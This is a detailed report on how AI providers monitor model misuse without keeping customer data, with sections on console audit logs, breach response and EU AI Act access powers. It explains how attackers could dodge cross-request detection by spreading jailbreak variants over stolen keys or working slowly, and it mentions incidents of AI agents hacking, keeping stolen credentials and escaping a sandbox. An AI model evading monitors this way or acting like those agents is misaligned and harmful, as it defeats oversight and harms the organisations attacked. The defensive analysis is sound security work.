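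Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the attempts. Stolen keys are also hard to spot this way, because each request made with one can look ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

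### The 30-day rule

Before June 2026, some businesses used Anthropic's models with zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic discarded prompts and outputs after processing them. On 9 June, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Other customers were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

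By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If the automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted unflagged text after 30 days unless the law required otherwise. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, it could keep flagged material for up to two years. The records of customers who used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stayed with the cloud provider instead of with Anthropic.

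Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that companies adding a vendor with access to sensitive data may have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Some customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they couldn't accept a reviewer at Anthropic, however careful the process. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose the questions.

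Anthropic had predicted in a report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the replacement was ready. By Anthropic's own reasoning, for up to 12 weeks it would have struggled to detect slow attacks through those customers' accounts.

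The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer now stores the records:

1. The customer sends a request, and the usual real-time filters check it.
2. The system encrypts a record of the exchange and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic and the cloud provider delete their temporary copies.
3. Anthropic's detection software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs this software.
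4. If it finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm and the identifiers of the conversations involved, but no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. According to Metz, Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data.

The customer holds the encryption keys, but its staff can't simply read the stored records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records are in a sealed format and may include the model's reasoning, which developers often keep from customers. A security team that receives an alert will therefore probably have to look up the conversation in the customer's own logs. Without those logs, the team may have little to investigate, but keeping them gives the customer a second set of records to protect.

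Anthropic had aimed for broad availability in the autumn, but the public beta it opened on 23 November is limited to eligible customers and does not yet support Microsoft's cloud. On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the standard interface for prompts and answers. It does not cover files that a customer uploads separately, results of batch jobs or sessions with Anthropic's hosted agents. A law firm that turned on the new system and then uploaded a client's contract as a file could still be storing that contract with Anthropic.

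### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Private Safety Processing will look for patterns across requests while customers keep zero data retention and their content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

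| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Anthropic's servers, or the cloud provider's for Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure or, as a planned option, OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
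| Who runs detection | Anthropic | Anthropic or the cloud provider, with Anthropic's software | OpenAI |
| Who reviews alerts | Reviewers approved by Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the developer learns | Possibly the full text of flagged conversations | An alert, metadata and what the customer reports | The type and severity of the problem, and anything the customer chooses to share |

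OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for a person to review.

The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In November, OpenAI began a closed test of Private Inference, which uses secure enclaves to protect prompts and answers while the model processes them.

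### What the new design leaves exposed

Moving the monitoring records to customers' accounts removes the most valuable target for an attacker, a single store of every customer's records. An attacker who breaks into one customer's storage gets only that customer's records and can't read them without the encryption keys. The provider's staff can't browse them either.

But the detection software has to unlock every customer's records to read them. An intruder who took over the software, or inserted malicious code into an update as the LiteLLM attackers did, could read many customers' records without accessing their storage accounts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also distinguishes what a company's employees can see from what its systems can see.

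Customers can narrow this gap. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. A customer whose key service logs every use of its key can check for bulk decryption outside those scans and call the provider if it finds any. Running the scanner in an enclave that releases only the few fields an alert needs would help more.

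Separate stores also make it harder to link the requests in an attack that uses several customers' accounts. Suppose the software raises an alert after 100 similar requests, and an attacker sends 600 variations of one request, split evenly across keys stolen from 20 companies. Each company's store would hold only 30 of them, too few to raise an alert, whereas a central store would hold all 600. Anthropic can compare alerts from different customers, but here it would have none to compare.

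An attacker can also evade the scans by working slowly. At three variations a day, all 600 take 200 days, and no 30-day window contains more than 90. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long its scanning window is or argued that 30 days is the right number. Keeping the window secret is defensible because an attacker would plan around it, but it means customers can't judge what the scans can catch.

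There is also no independent evidence on how well either system works. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* examined the two plans around the beginning of September, neither company had published an outside audit of its design. Coverage of Anthropic's November launch mentions no independent test of detection. A useful test would have outsiders hide staged attacks in the traffic of consenting customers, then count how many the software found and how many false alarms it raised. Even if the software caught all 30 staged attacks in such a test, it could still be missing up to about 10% of attacks of that kind.

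### When customers review themselves

The reviewer's loyalties matter as much as the software. If someone steals a company's key, the company wants to stop them, and its own staff are best placed to recognise requests that nobody there would have made. Staff are also a reasonable choice of reviewer if an employee is misusing the model, unless that employee works in the security team.

However, if the customer is behind the misuse, the alert goes to the people who arranged it. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic receives only metadata and the customer's own account of what it found. A dishonest customer could describe every alert as an authorised security test. Anthropic would see that the alerts kept coming and could refuse further service, but it couldn't check the explanation.

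OpenAI's version is harder for a dishonest customer to evade. OpenAI can act on the signal alone, and a customer that objects can appeal by sharing the relevant content, so a customer can't avoid action by staying silent. But an honest hospital or law firm may have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI records it is supposed to protect. A neutral reviewer, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules and able to tell the provider only "justified" or "not justified", would be fairer to both sides.

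A customer who controls storage might also delete the incriminating records or withdraw the key before a scan. The provider knows how many requests it has served, so it can compare that number with the number of records the scanner finds. It should treat a shortfall as an alert in its own right.

Honest customers still have to staff the review of alerts. If the system flagged 0.1% of a company's million daily conversations, the company would have 1,000 alerts to review each day. At ten minutes each, that would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Storage is cheap by comparison. A month's thirty million conversations, at 100,000 bytes each, take up 3,000 GB, which costs about $60 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Before turning the system on, a customer should ask how many alerts similar companies receive.

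### The Mixpanel breach

Suppliers without access to prompts may still hold records that attackers want. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025, an attacker broke into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about those users. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the attacker got in with a phishing text message.

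OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the dataset may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user and organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, answers, passwords, keys, session tokens or payment details, so OpenAI didn't ask anyone to change a password or replace a key. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data for phishing. A message is more convincing if it correctly names the recipient's organisation and account number, and some of the people affected probably manage their company's keys.

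Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (sources differ) and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day. It removed Mixpanel from its live services, notified those affected, ended its use of the company and began wider security reviews of its other vendors. On 19 December, it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

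Dropping the supplier prevented further losses but couldn't recover the stolen data. Sending the supplier less data would have limited the harm more. An analytics service can count visits and follow someone from page to page using a random number instead of a name and email address, as long as the client keeps the list that links the two.

### How much to keep, and for how long

The same question applies to full conversations. A monitoring service that handles a million conversations a day holds 30 million at any time if it keeps them all for 30 days. If it keeps only the 0.1% that its filter flags, but for two years, it holds 730,000 (1,000 a day for 730 days).

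The smaller archive holds about 2% as many conversations as the larger one, and it lets investigators recognise someone who returns after a year. But it contains only conversations that looked suspicious at the time. If an attack consists of 200 requests, each as likely to be flagged as an ordinary request (0.1%), there is an 82% chance that the service keeps none of them. Even if it keeps one, investigators can't look back at the other 199 to see what the attacker was doing.

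The service also loses the record of normal behaviour that would make a stolen key stand out. If a company's key has always been used for short questions about invoices during office hours, a night of requests about server software is a warning sign, but the service needs the earlier requests to notice the change. And if researchers later discover a new kind of attack, the service can't search past unflagged conversations for it.

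Thirty days can also be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a break-in that one of its models had carried out during a test in January, and it could do so only because it still had the transcripts. Keeping all conversations for 30 days and flagged ones for two years brings the total to about 30.7 million conversations, so keeping the flagged ones longer adds little risk for anyone who already accepts the risk of keeping everything for 30 days. The flagged conversations should have stronger protection, though, because a thief who took them would get the most sensitive conversations already separated from the rest.

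These totals assume deletion happens on time. In The New York Times's copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. A year under such an order would add 365 million conversations to the example. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it didn't have their data. Neither company has addressed whether a suit against an AI provider could reach logs in its customers' accounts. Data-protection law also limits how long a service may keep personal information.

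### Sampling, redaction and keys

A service that can't justify keeping every conversation could keep a random 1% for 30 days, which is 300,000 conversations in the example. Reviewers can use this sample to measure the filter. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the sample contains about 30 harmful conversations that the filter missed, which is enough to learn what it misses.

A 1% sample of requests is much worse at catching a particular attacker. An attack of 200 requests leaves two in the sample on average, and has a 13% chance of leaving none. Sampling whole accounts works better for finding patterns, because the service has every request from the accounts it picked, but it has nothing from the other 99%, so a single attacker will usually escape. The service can partly make up for this by always including new accounts and those whose behaviour has just changed.

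*OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes a model with public weights that finds and masks personal details in text. A customer can run such a filter before the text is stored. Redacting it afterwards is less safe because the originals may survive in backups.

If 1% of the 30 million conversations contain a password or key, and the filter finds 98% of those, it misses 6,000. Redaction can also hide evidence, because if the filter replaces every password with the same placeholder, nobody can tell that one stolen password turned up in five sessions. The filter can instead replace each password with a code calculated from the password and a secret key, so the same password always produces the same code. Whoever holds the secret key could test guesses at short passwords, so that key shouldn't be in the monitoring service.

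Customers can protect the data a service keeps by having it encrypted with a key they hold. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes how a customer creates a key in Amazon's key service and sets a policy that lets Anthropic's systems use it. Data stored before the customer turns this on, such as earlier conversations, stays under Anthropic's key, so the company recommends starting with a new workspace.

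A thief who copies the encrypted files can't read them without access to the key. Encryption doesn't protect against an intruder who controls software that the policy allows to use the key, or against anyone who can read the prompt while the model is processing it. During a breach, the customer can withdraw permission to use the key. The customer should rehearse this on a test workspace to check that old conversations no longer open. Withdrawing permission also stops the provider from monitoring the account, so the contract should specify how long the provider will keep serving it unmonitored.

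## Detecting misuse of a console and responding to a breach

A console needs a separate log of what each privileged account does, so that the provider can catch an administrator who copies stored conversations or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. The conversations themselves help the provider catch customers who misuse a model, but they are much less useful against these two threats.

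### What to record

The engineer who came to look for two hospitals' missing traces might leave an entry like this one:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Engineer 14, from the supplier | Whom to ask, and which other sessions to examine |
| Approval | Request 2207, approved by the hospital's records manager | Whether anyone agreed to the action |
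| Tenant | North Hospital | Whom to warn |
| Command | Open traces 5,001 to 5,040 | Whether the engineer went beyond the request |
| Result | 38 opened, 2 refused | What the engineer actually saw |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:07:22.418 UTC | The order of events across several systems |

Most of these fields are standard. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the logging controls of NIST, the US standards institute. These controls require the event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone involved. The basic list doesn't include the approval, so the console's operator has to add it. Otherwise an investigator can see that the engineer opened 38 traces but not whether the hospital had agreed.

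*Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, by Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from the US, the UK and other countries, suggests adding a session number and the network address to log entries. For cloud services, it recommends logging reads as well as changes. Reads are especially important on a console, because a thief who copies records may not change anything. The log should not include the text of the traces or any credentials, or it becomes another store of secrets.

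Privileged-action logs also need to be kept longer than conversations. ASD's ACSC notes that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that default retention periods are often too short. At 1,000 bytes per entry, a console that logs 10,000 actions a day needs only about 7.3 GB to store two years of logs.

### A copy the administrators can't change

An administrator who can delete log entries can hide their other actions. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9* reproduces NIST's warning that privileged users who are themselves under audit may block logging or alter the records. An intruder with an administrator's login could do the same. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* reproduces NIST's remedy, which is to keep the records on a different system so that a break-in at one doesn't compromise the other.

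The console can send each log entry immediately to storage that has its own administrators. Its credential for that storage should let it add entries but not overwrite or delete them. Each tenant should also get a copy of the entries about its own systems, since the operator's console and storage administrators may still answer to the same manager.

An approved cloud service may not do all this. FedRAMP requires separate storage only in Class D, the strictest of the three baselines on its page. None of the three includes NIST's control requiring two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

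An intruder could stop the console from sending new log entries without changing the old ones. To detect this, the console can send a test entry every minute, and the log storage can raise an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive. While the log is down, the console should refuse exports and permission changes. It should still allow an emergency stop and save the log entry for it locally until the connection returns.

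### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain makes changes to old entries detectable. The console calculates a hash, or fingerprint, from each new entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it.

Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to work out by hand. This toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of items in the new entry and keeps the last three digits of the result. It starts from an agreed value of 500.

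| Entry | Items | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer opens traces | 40 | 7 × 500 + 40 = 3,540 | 540 |
| 2. Engineer exports traces | 900 | 7 × 540 + 900 = 4,680 | 680 |
| 3. Engineer deletes an export schedule | 1 | 7 × 680 + 1 = 4,761 | 761 |

Suppose the engineer later changes the recorded number of exported traces from 900 to 9. The second calculation then gives 3,789, so the second hash should be 789, which doesn't match the stored 680. If the engineer replaces 680 with 789, the third hash should be 524, which doesn't match the stored 761.

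The engineer could replace that one too, and the whole chain would look correct. But if the hospital received the hash 761 when the console wrote the third entry, it can see that the log has changed. Somebody else must therefore hold a recent hash for the chain to protect against a person who controls the whole log.

The toy version is also easy to defeat, because an entry recording 1,900 exported traces would give the same result, 680, as one recording 900. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

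Even a perfect hash chain has limits. If the console sends out a hash once an hour, an intruder can rewrite any entry logged since the last one without causing a mismatch. A mismatch shows that someone changed the log but doesn't restore the original, which is another reason to keep a separate copy. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the console wrote it, such as one that names an engineer when a thief was using the engineer's session.

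Above all, the chain can't prove that the console recorded every action. If the export never produced a log entry, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. The best way to check for missing entries is to compare the log with a record from another system. If the storage provider's log shows that someone read 940 traces and the console's log accounts for only 40, the operator must still account for the other 900.

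### The Entra flaw, 2025

A flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, which many organisations use to manage logins and permissions, showed how much an attacker could do without leaving a record. According to *One Token to rule them all*, by the Dutch security researcher Mollema, a token from his own test tenant would have let him act as any user in almost any other organisation's tenant, including as a Global Admin, the most powerful role. He was unable to test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

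The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, combined two weaknesses. Microsoft's internal services used tokens that let them act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check properly which tenant a token came from. Stricter login policies wouldn't have protected customers, because the tokens bypassed those policies.

An intruder who only read data could have obtained users' personal details, security policies and some recovery keys for encrypted disks without leaving a trace in the victim's tenant. Microsoft's systems did not log when they issued these tokens, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant anyway. The old interface didn't log individual requests either.

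Changes, however, usually did leave an entry in the victim's audit log. The entry would have made them look like the work of a legitimate administrator, except that it combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for that combination.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft released a worldwide fix three days later, added further restrictions in August and published its advisory on 4 September. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025) lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no customer action. Microsoft first scored its severity at 9.0, then corrected the score to the maximum of 10.0 because it had wrongly marked the attack as difficult.

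Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. Mollema reports the same result and attributes it to Microsoft's internal records. Neither the advisory nor Gallagher's statement specifies which records Microsoft searched, and customers had no log of reads to check. The fix required no action from customers, but they could still search their audit logs for suspicious changes.

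Microsoft already knew that this kind of access was dangerous. Six days before Mollema's report, Microsoft (2025) said more than 200 engineers had helped remove over 1,000 cases of excessive access between its own applications. Mollema complained that the company didn't disclose how many services still used the tokens.

Providing the missing log took longer than fixing the flaw. Elastic's *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs* says customers couldn't get request logs for the old interface until early 2026. In May, DeJesus (2026) reported in *Diagnostic Settings and Logging* that he had turned the log on and sent 18 test requests, but none had appeared. A Microsoft moderator replied that his settings looked correct and that the log might not work in every tenant.

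Clients of an AI console face a similar problem if the operator's internal software can read their records. They should ask whether such a read would appear in their own copy of the log, then have the operator read a record and check their copy for the entry.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a complete log is too long for people to read, so operators use software to flag suspicious sessions. Suppose a console has 10,000 privileged sessions in a month, one of which is misuse. The detector catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions:

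- Real alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 on average
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100
- Share of alerts that are real: 0.95 ÷ 100.94 = 0.94%

Fewer than one alert in 100 indicates actual misuse. At 15 minutes each, the alerts take about 25 hours to investigate, and a tired reviewer may well dismiss the real one. Catching every misuse would raise the share of real alerts only to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8.7%.

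Approved task scopes can help as much as a better detector. Each scope lists the tenant, records and hours that an engineer's request covers, and the console refuses anything else. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sessions include a refused request, and the misuse is one of them. If reviewers look only at alerts from those sessions, and the detector still flags 1% of the honest ones, they get about two false alarms, and roughly one alert in three is real. The detector may flag honest sessions in this group more often than that. At 10%, there are 20 false alarms and about one alert in 22 is real.

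This method misses a thief who stays within the approved scope, though that thief can see only what the request covers.

Small egress limits also narrow the search. If each trace is 100,000 bytes and the engineer may export 20 MB in a session, one stolen session can expose at most 200 traces by that route. Investigators can start with the traces the engineer's account could open instead of searching millions. The operator should also add up exports over several weeks, because a thief could take 200 traces in each of many sessions. Any credentials the account could read still need replacing, however little it exported.

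### The first 72 hours of a breach

Hurel and colleagues list "assume breach" among the established security principles behind their controls. For a console operator, it means writing the response plan as though an intruder will get in. These deadlines are a reasonable starting point for a console with a few hundred tenants. The clock starts when the person on call decides that an alert is probably real:

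| Deadline | Action | Proof that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Cut access: disable the account, end its sessions and cancel the keys it created. If it had administrator powers, disconnect the console from every tenant | The old login, sessions and keys all fail |
| 1 hour | Preserve the logs, stop automatic deletion and copy the affected machines' memory and disks | A second person can open the copies, and their hashes match |
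| 2 hours | Tell all tenants what is known and which keys they should cancel | Someone at each tenant has confirmed receipt |
| 24 hours | Replace every credential the intruder could have reached | Each old credential fails when the team tries it |
| 72 hours | Restore service from a clean state | A test tenant works, and each real tenant has approved its reconnection |

Switching off a machine to cut an intruder's access can destroy evidence, because its memory may contain the intruder's commands and stolen keys. It is usually better to disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running until the team has copied the memory. If the intruder is still causing damage and nobody can disconnect the machine, switching it off takes priority over preserving the evidence.

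Some credentials can't be revoked before they expire. Mollema found that nobody could revoke the tokens in the Entra case, which stayed valid for 24 hours. If a console uses similar tokens, the team has to keep the service that accepts them blocked until the last one expires, because disabling the account isn't enough.

The operator should send the first message to every tenant, even those with no sign of intrusion, because the console may not have logged what the intruder read. The operator can say that it doesn't yet know whom the breach affected, and give a time for the next update. It should use phone numbers and addresses stored outside the console, since the intruder may be reading messages inside it. Legal deadlines for reporting the breach may already be running.

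Replacing credentials usually takes the most work. If 200 tenants have five keys each on the console, the team has to replace 1,000 keys. At three minutes a key, that is 50 hours of work, so two people working around the clock would miss the 24-hour deadline. A script can do most of this work if the operator has written and tested it beforehand.

The team should work from the inventory's list of everything the account could reach, and first cancel any credential that can create others. It also has to confirm that all the old keys have stopped working, because Aqua Security's failure to replace all of its keys made the later attack on LiteLLM possible.

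A backup is clean only if it was made before the intruder arrived, so last night's may not be. The team should rebuild the software from versions whose hashes it has checked, and compare every account, key and setting with its approved request. If the team cannot tell when the break-in began, recreating the accounts and settings from the approved requests is safer than restoring them from a backup. Reconnecting tenants a few at a time limits the damage if the team has missed something.

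### Monitoring while the console is off

Disconnecting the console could leave 200 tenants' AI systems running unmonitored. NIST has two controls for this kind of problem, and FedRAMP reproduces both. One is a backup way of logging when the main one fails, and the other is a reduced service when there is no backup.

A backup monitor can be much simpler than the console. It needs to track actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, along with blocked requests and sudden jumps in spending. It should have its own login and administrators and, if possible, its own software. Otherwise, an intruder who took over the console could take over the backup too.

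Each tenant also needs its own way to stop its AI systems, and enough storage to keep its records until the console is back online. A tenant with 5,000 conversations a day, at 100,000 bytes each, would need 1.5 GB for a three-day outage. The operator can scan those records afterwards, but someone at the tenant has to handle urgent alerts during the outage.

If a tenant has no backup monitor, it should limit what its AI systems can do. A hospital's appointment assistant could keep answering questions about opening hours but pass cancellation requests to a receptionist. A tenant that can't separate tasks this way may have to switch the assistant off, and should decide this before an emergency.

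### Rehearsing the response

A tabletop exercise is a simple way to start. In two hours, the team can talk through a hypothetical breach and might discover that nobody knows who may disconnect the console, or that the tenants' phone numbers are three years old. But the exercise won't reveal that a backup is unreadable or that a revoked key still works.

The operator needs to run a live exercise at least once a year, using a test tenant with invented records. Two organisers approve a staged misuse, such as an engineer's account exporting traces that its access request didn't cover. The on-call staff, who don't know when the exercise will happen, cut the account's access, preserve the logs, replace the test tenant's credentials and rebuild the console on spare machines. They also call real tenants to check their contact details, making clear that it is an exercise.

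The operator should run one rehearsal in which the intruder controls an administrator's account and can read the team's chat, and another while the most experienced person is on holiday. The operator should also agree a time with tenants to practise disconnecting the real console, because the backup monitor may depend on it in ways nobody has noticed.

The most useful measurements come from these exercises:

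- Time from the staged misuse to the first alert, and from the alert until the old login, sessions and keys all fail. An average can hide one night when nobody answered, so the operator should also report the slowest result.
- Share of planted actions, including reads, that appear correctly in the tenant's copy of the log. Any missing action needs an explanation.
- Share of reachable credentials that the team replaced and tested. A result of 99% sounds good, but with 1,000 credentials it means that ten still work.
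- Share of tenants that confirmed the warning within two hours.
- Time without essential monitoring after the console went off.
- Time to restore a working console from a clean state, and the date of the last successful attempt.

The number of alerts closed each month is a poor measure of readiness, because a team can raise it by dismissing alerts faster. A better measure is how many staged cases the reviewers recognise when a few are hidden among the real alerts.

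## Meeting audit and legal duties

The results of those exercises are also much of what an auditor or regulator will ask to see. Three legal questions need separate answers: when outsiders have a right to access, what security people with access must maintain, and when someone must report a breach. For example, a gateway vendor may have to report a break-in within a day even though no law entitles an outside evaluator to test its product.

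### What the European Commission can ask for

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, for their technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). Each request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

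Article 92 covers access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, may evaluate a model if the requested information wasn't enough to judge compliance or if the office is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

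The Act doesn't specify how deep this access can go, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does. The European Commission may ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system while using it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. This access goes beyond the deepest level defined by Charnock and colleagues, which doesn't mention the weights.

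The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the components, tools, conditions and time limit. The regulation doesn't settle where the weights must be during the evaluation, so a developer can propose keeping them on its own servers, as long as this doesn't materially impede the evaluation. The best time to make this proposal is during the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold before requesting access.

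*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. However, if a developer grants access, an intruder in an evaluator's account might be able to copy the model's weights.

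The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The two-year retention period suggested earlier for console logs would therefore be too short for a developer's records of who received access to a model and why.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives outsiders a more routine way to get access to models. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code requires "appropriate" access, but the meaning of "appropriate" is still disputed.

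### How the Commission has used its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on their summer incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Enforcement of the AI Act rules began on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

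The first formal requests followed within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Mondaq dates both to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

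In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers questioned whether the Act applied. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market.

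No court has tested that interpretation. The Commission might have a firmer basis in the Hugging Face case if one of the models was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI said the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That wording suggests Sol was already available, though not necessarily in the EU.

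On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

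As of late November, the public record showed requests for information but no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. An open letter described by Uuk urged EU leaders to support evaluations and fines. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The AI Office may not have enough staff for many evaluations. Before these powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40.

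### Who checks the people with access

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to the independent experts.

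Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, information security protocols. It may dismiss an expert who later fails to protect secrets. But the regulation doesn't specify a security standard, require a test of the expert's systems or assign an outside body to inspect them. Developers can object that an expert lacks the required skills or independence, but the regulation doesn't expressly list poor security as a ground for objection.

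The regulation also has no extra security requirement for an expert who holds secrets from several developers. The Commission must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but only when judging independence. An expert with confidential files from four companies could pass the same security check as one with files from a single company, although a break-in would expose the files of all four.

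Another rule conflicts with the logging advice in the previous section. The Commission may tell a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because the log could show the developer the test questions. But without a log, the developer can't tell the evaluator from someone using the evaluator's stolen login. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log.

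As a compromise, a developer could propose encrypting each log entry with a key that only the Commission holds. The developer would see when somebody connected and how much data was sent out, but not the evaluator's questions. If either side suspected a theft, the Commission could decrypt the entries. The developer could also limit how much data leaves without reading any of the evaluator's work.

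The Commission's own systems come under a 2023 regulation on cybersecurity in EU institutions. A board made up mostly of those institutions' representatives monitors how they apply it, so they largely check one another. Attackers have already used the Trivy compromise to enter a Commission cloud account.

California also concentrates sensitive reports in one office. Under its frontier AI law, SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to O'Melveny. The office must protect the reports from intruders and limit access to staff who need them. Officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing reports to other parts of government, according to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing of the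 office's systems, but the state's general IT rules still apply.

Private evaluators' security depends mainly on their contract with each developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accountants of listed companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Those standards could usefully require tests of how auditors store developers' secrets. Until such a body exists, developers that share an evaluator could jointly pay for a yearly test of its systems and each receive the results.

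### Reporting a breach in Europe

For most console operators, general laws on data and security matter more than the AI Act. Three of them have reporting deadlines:

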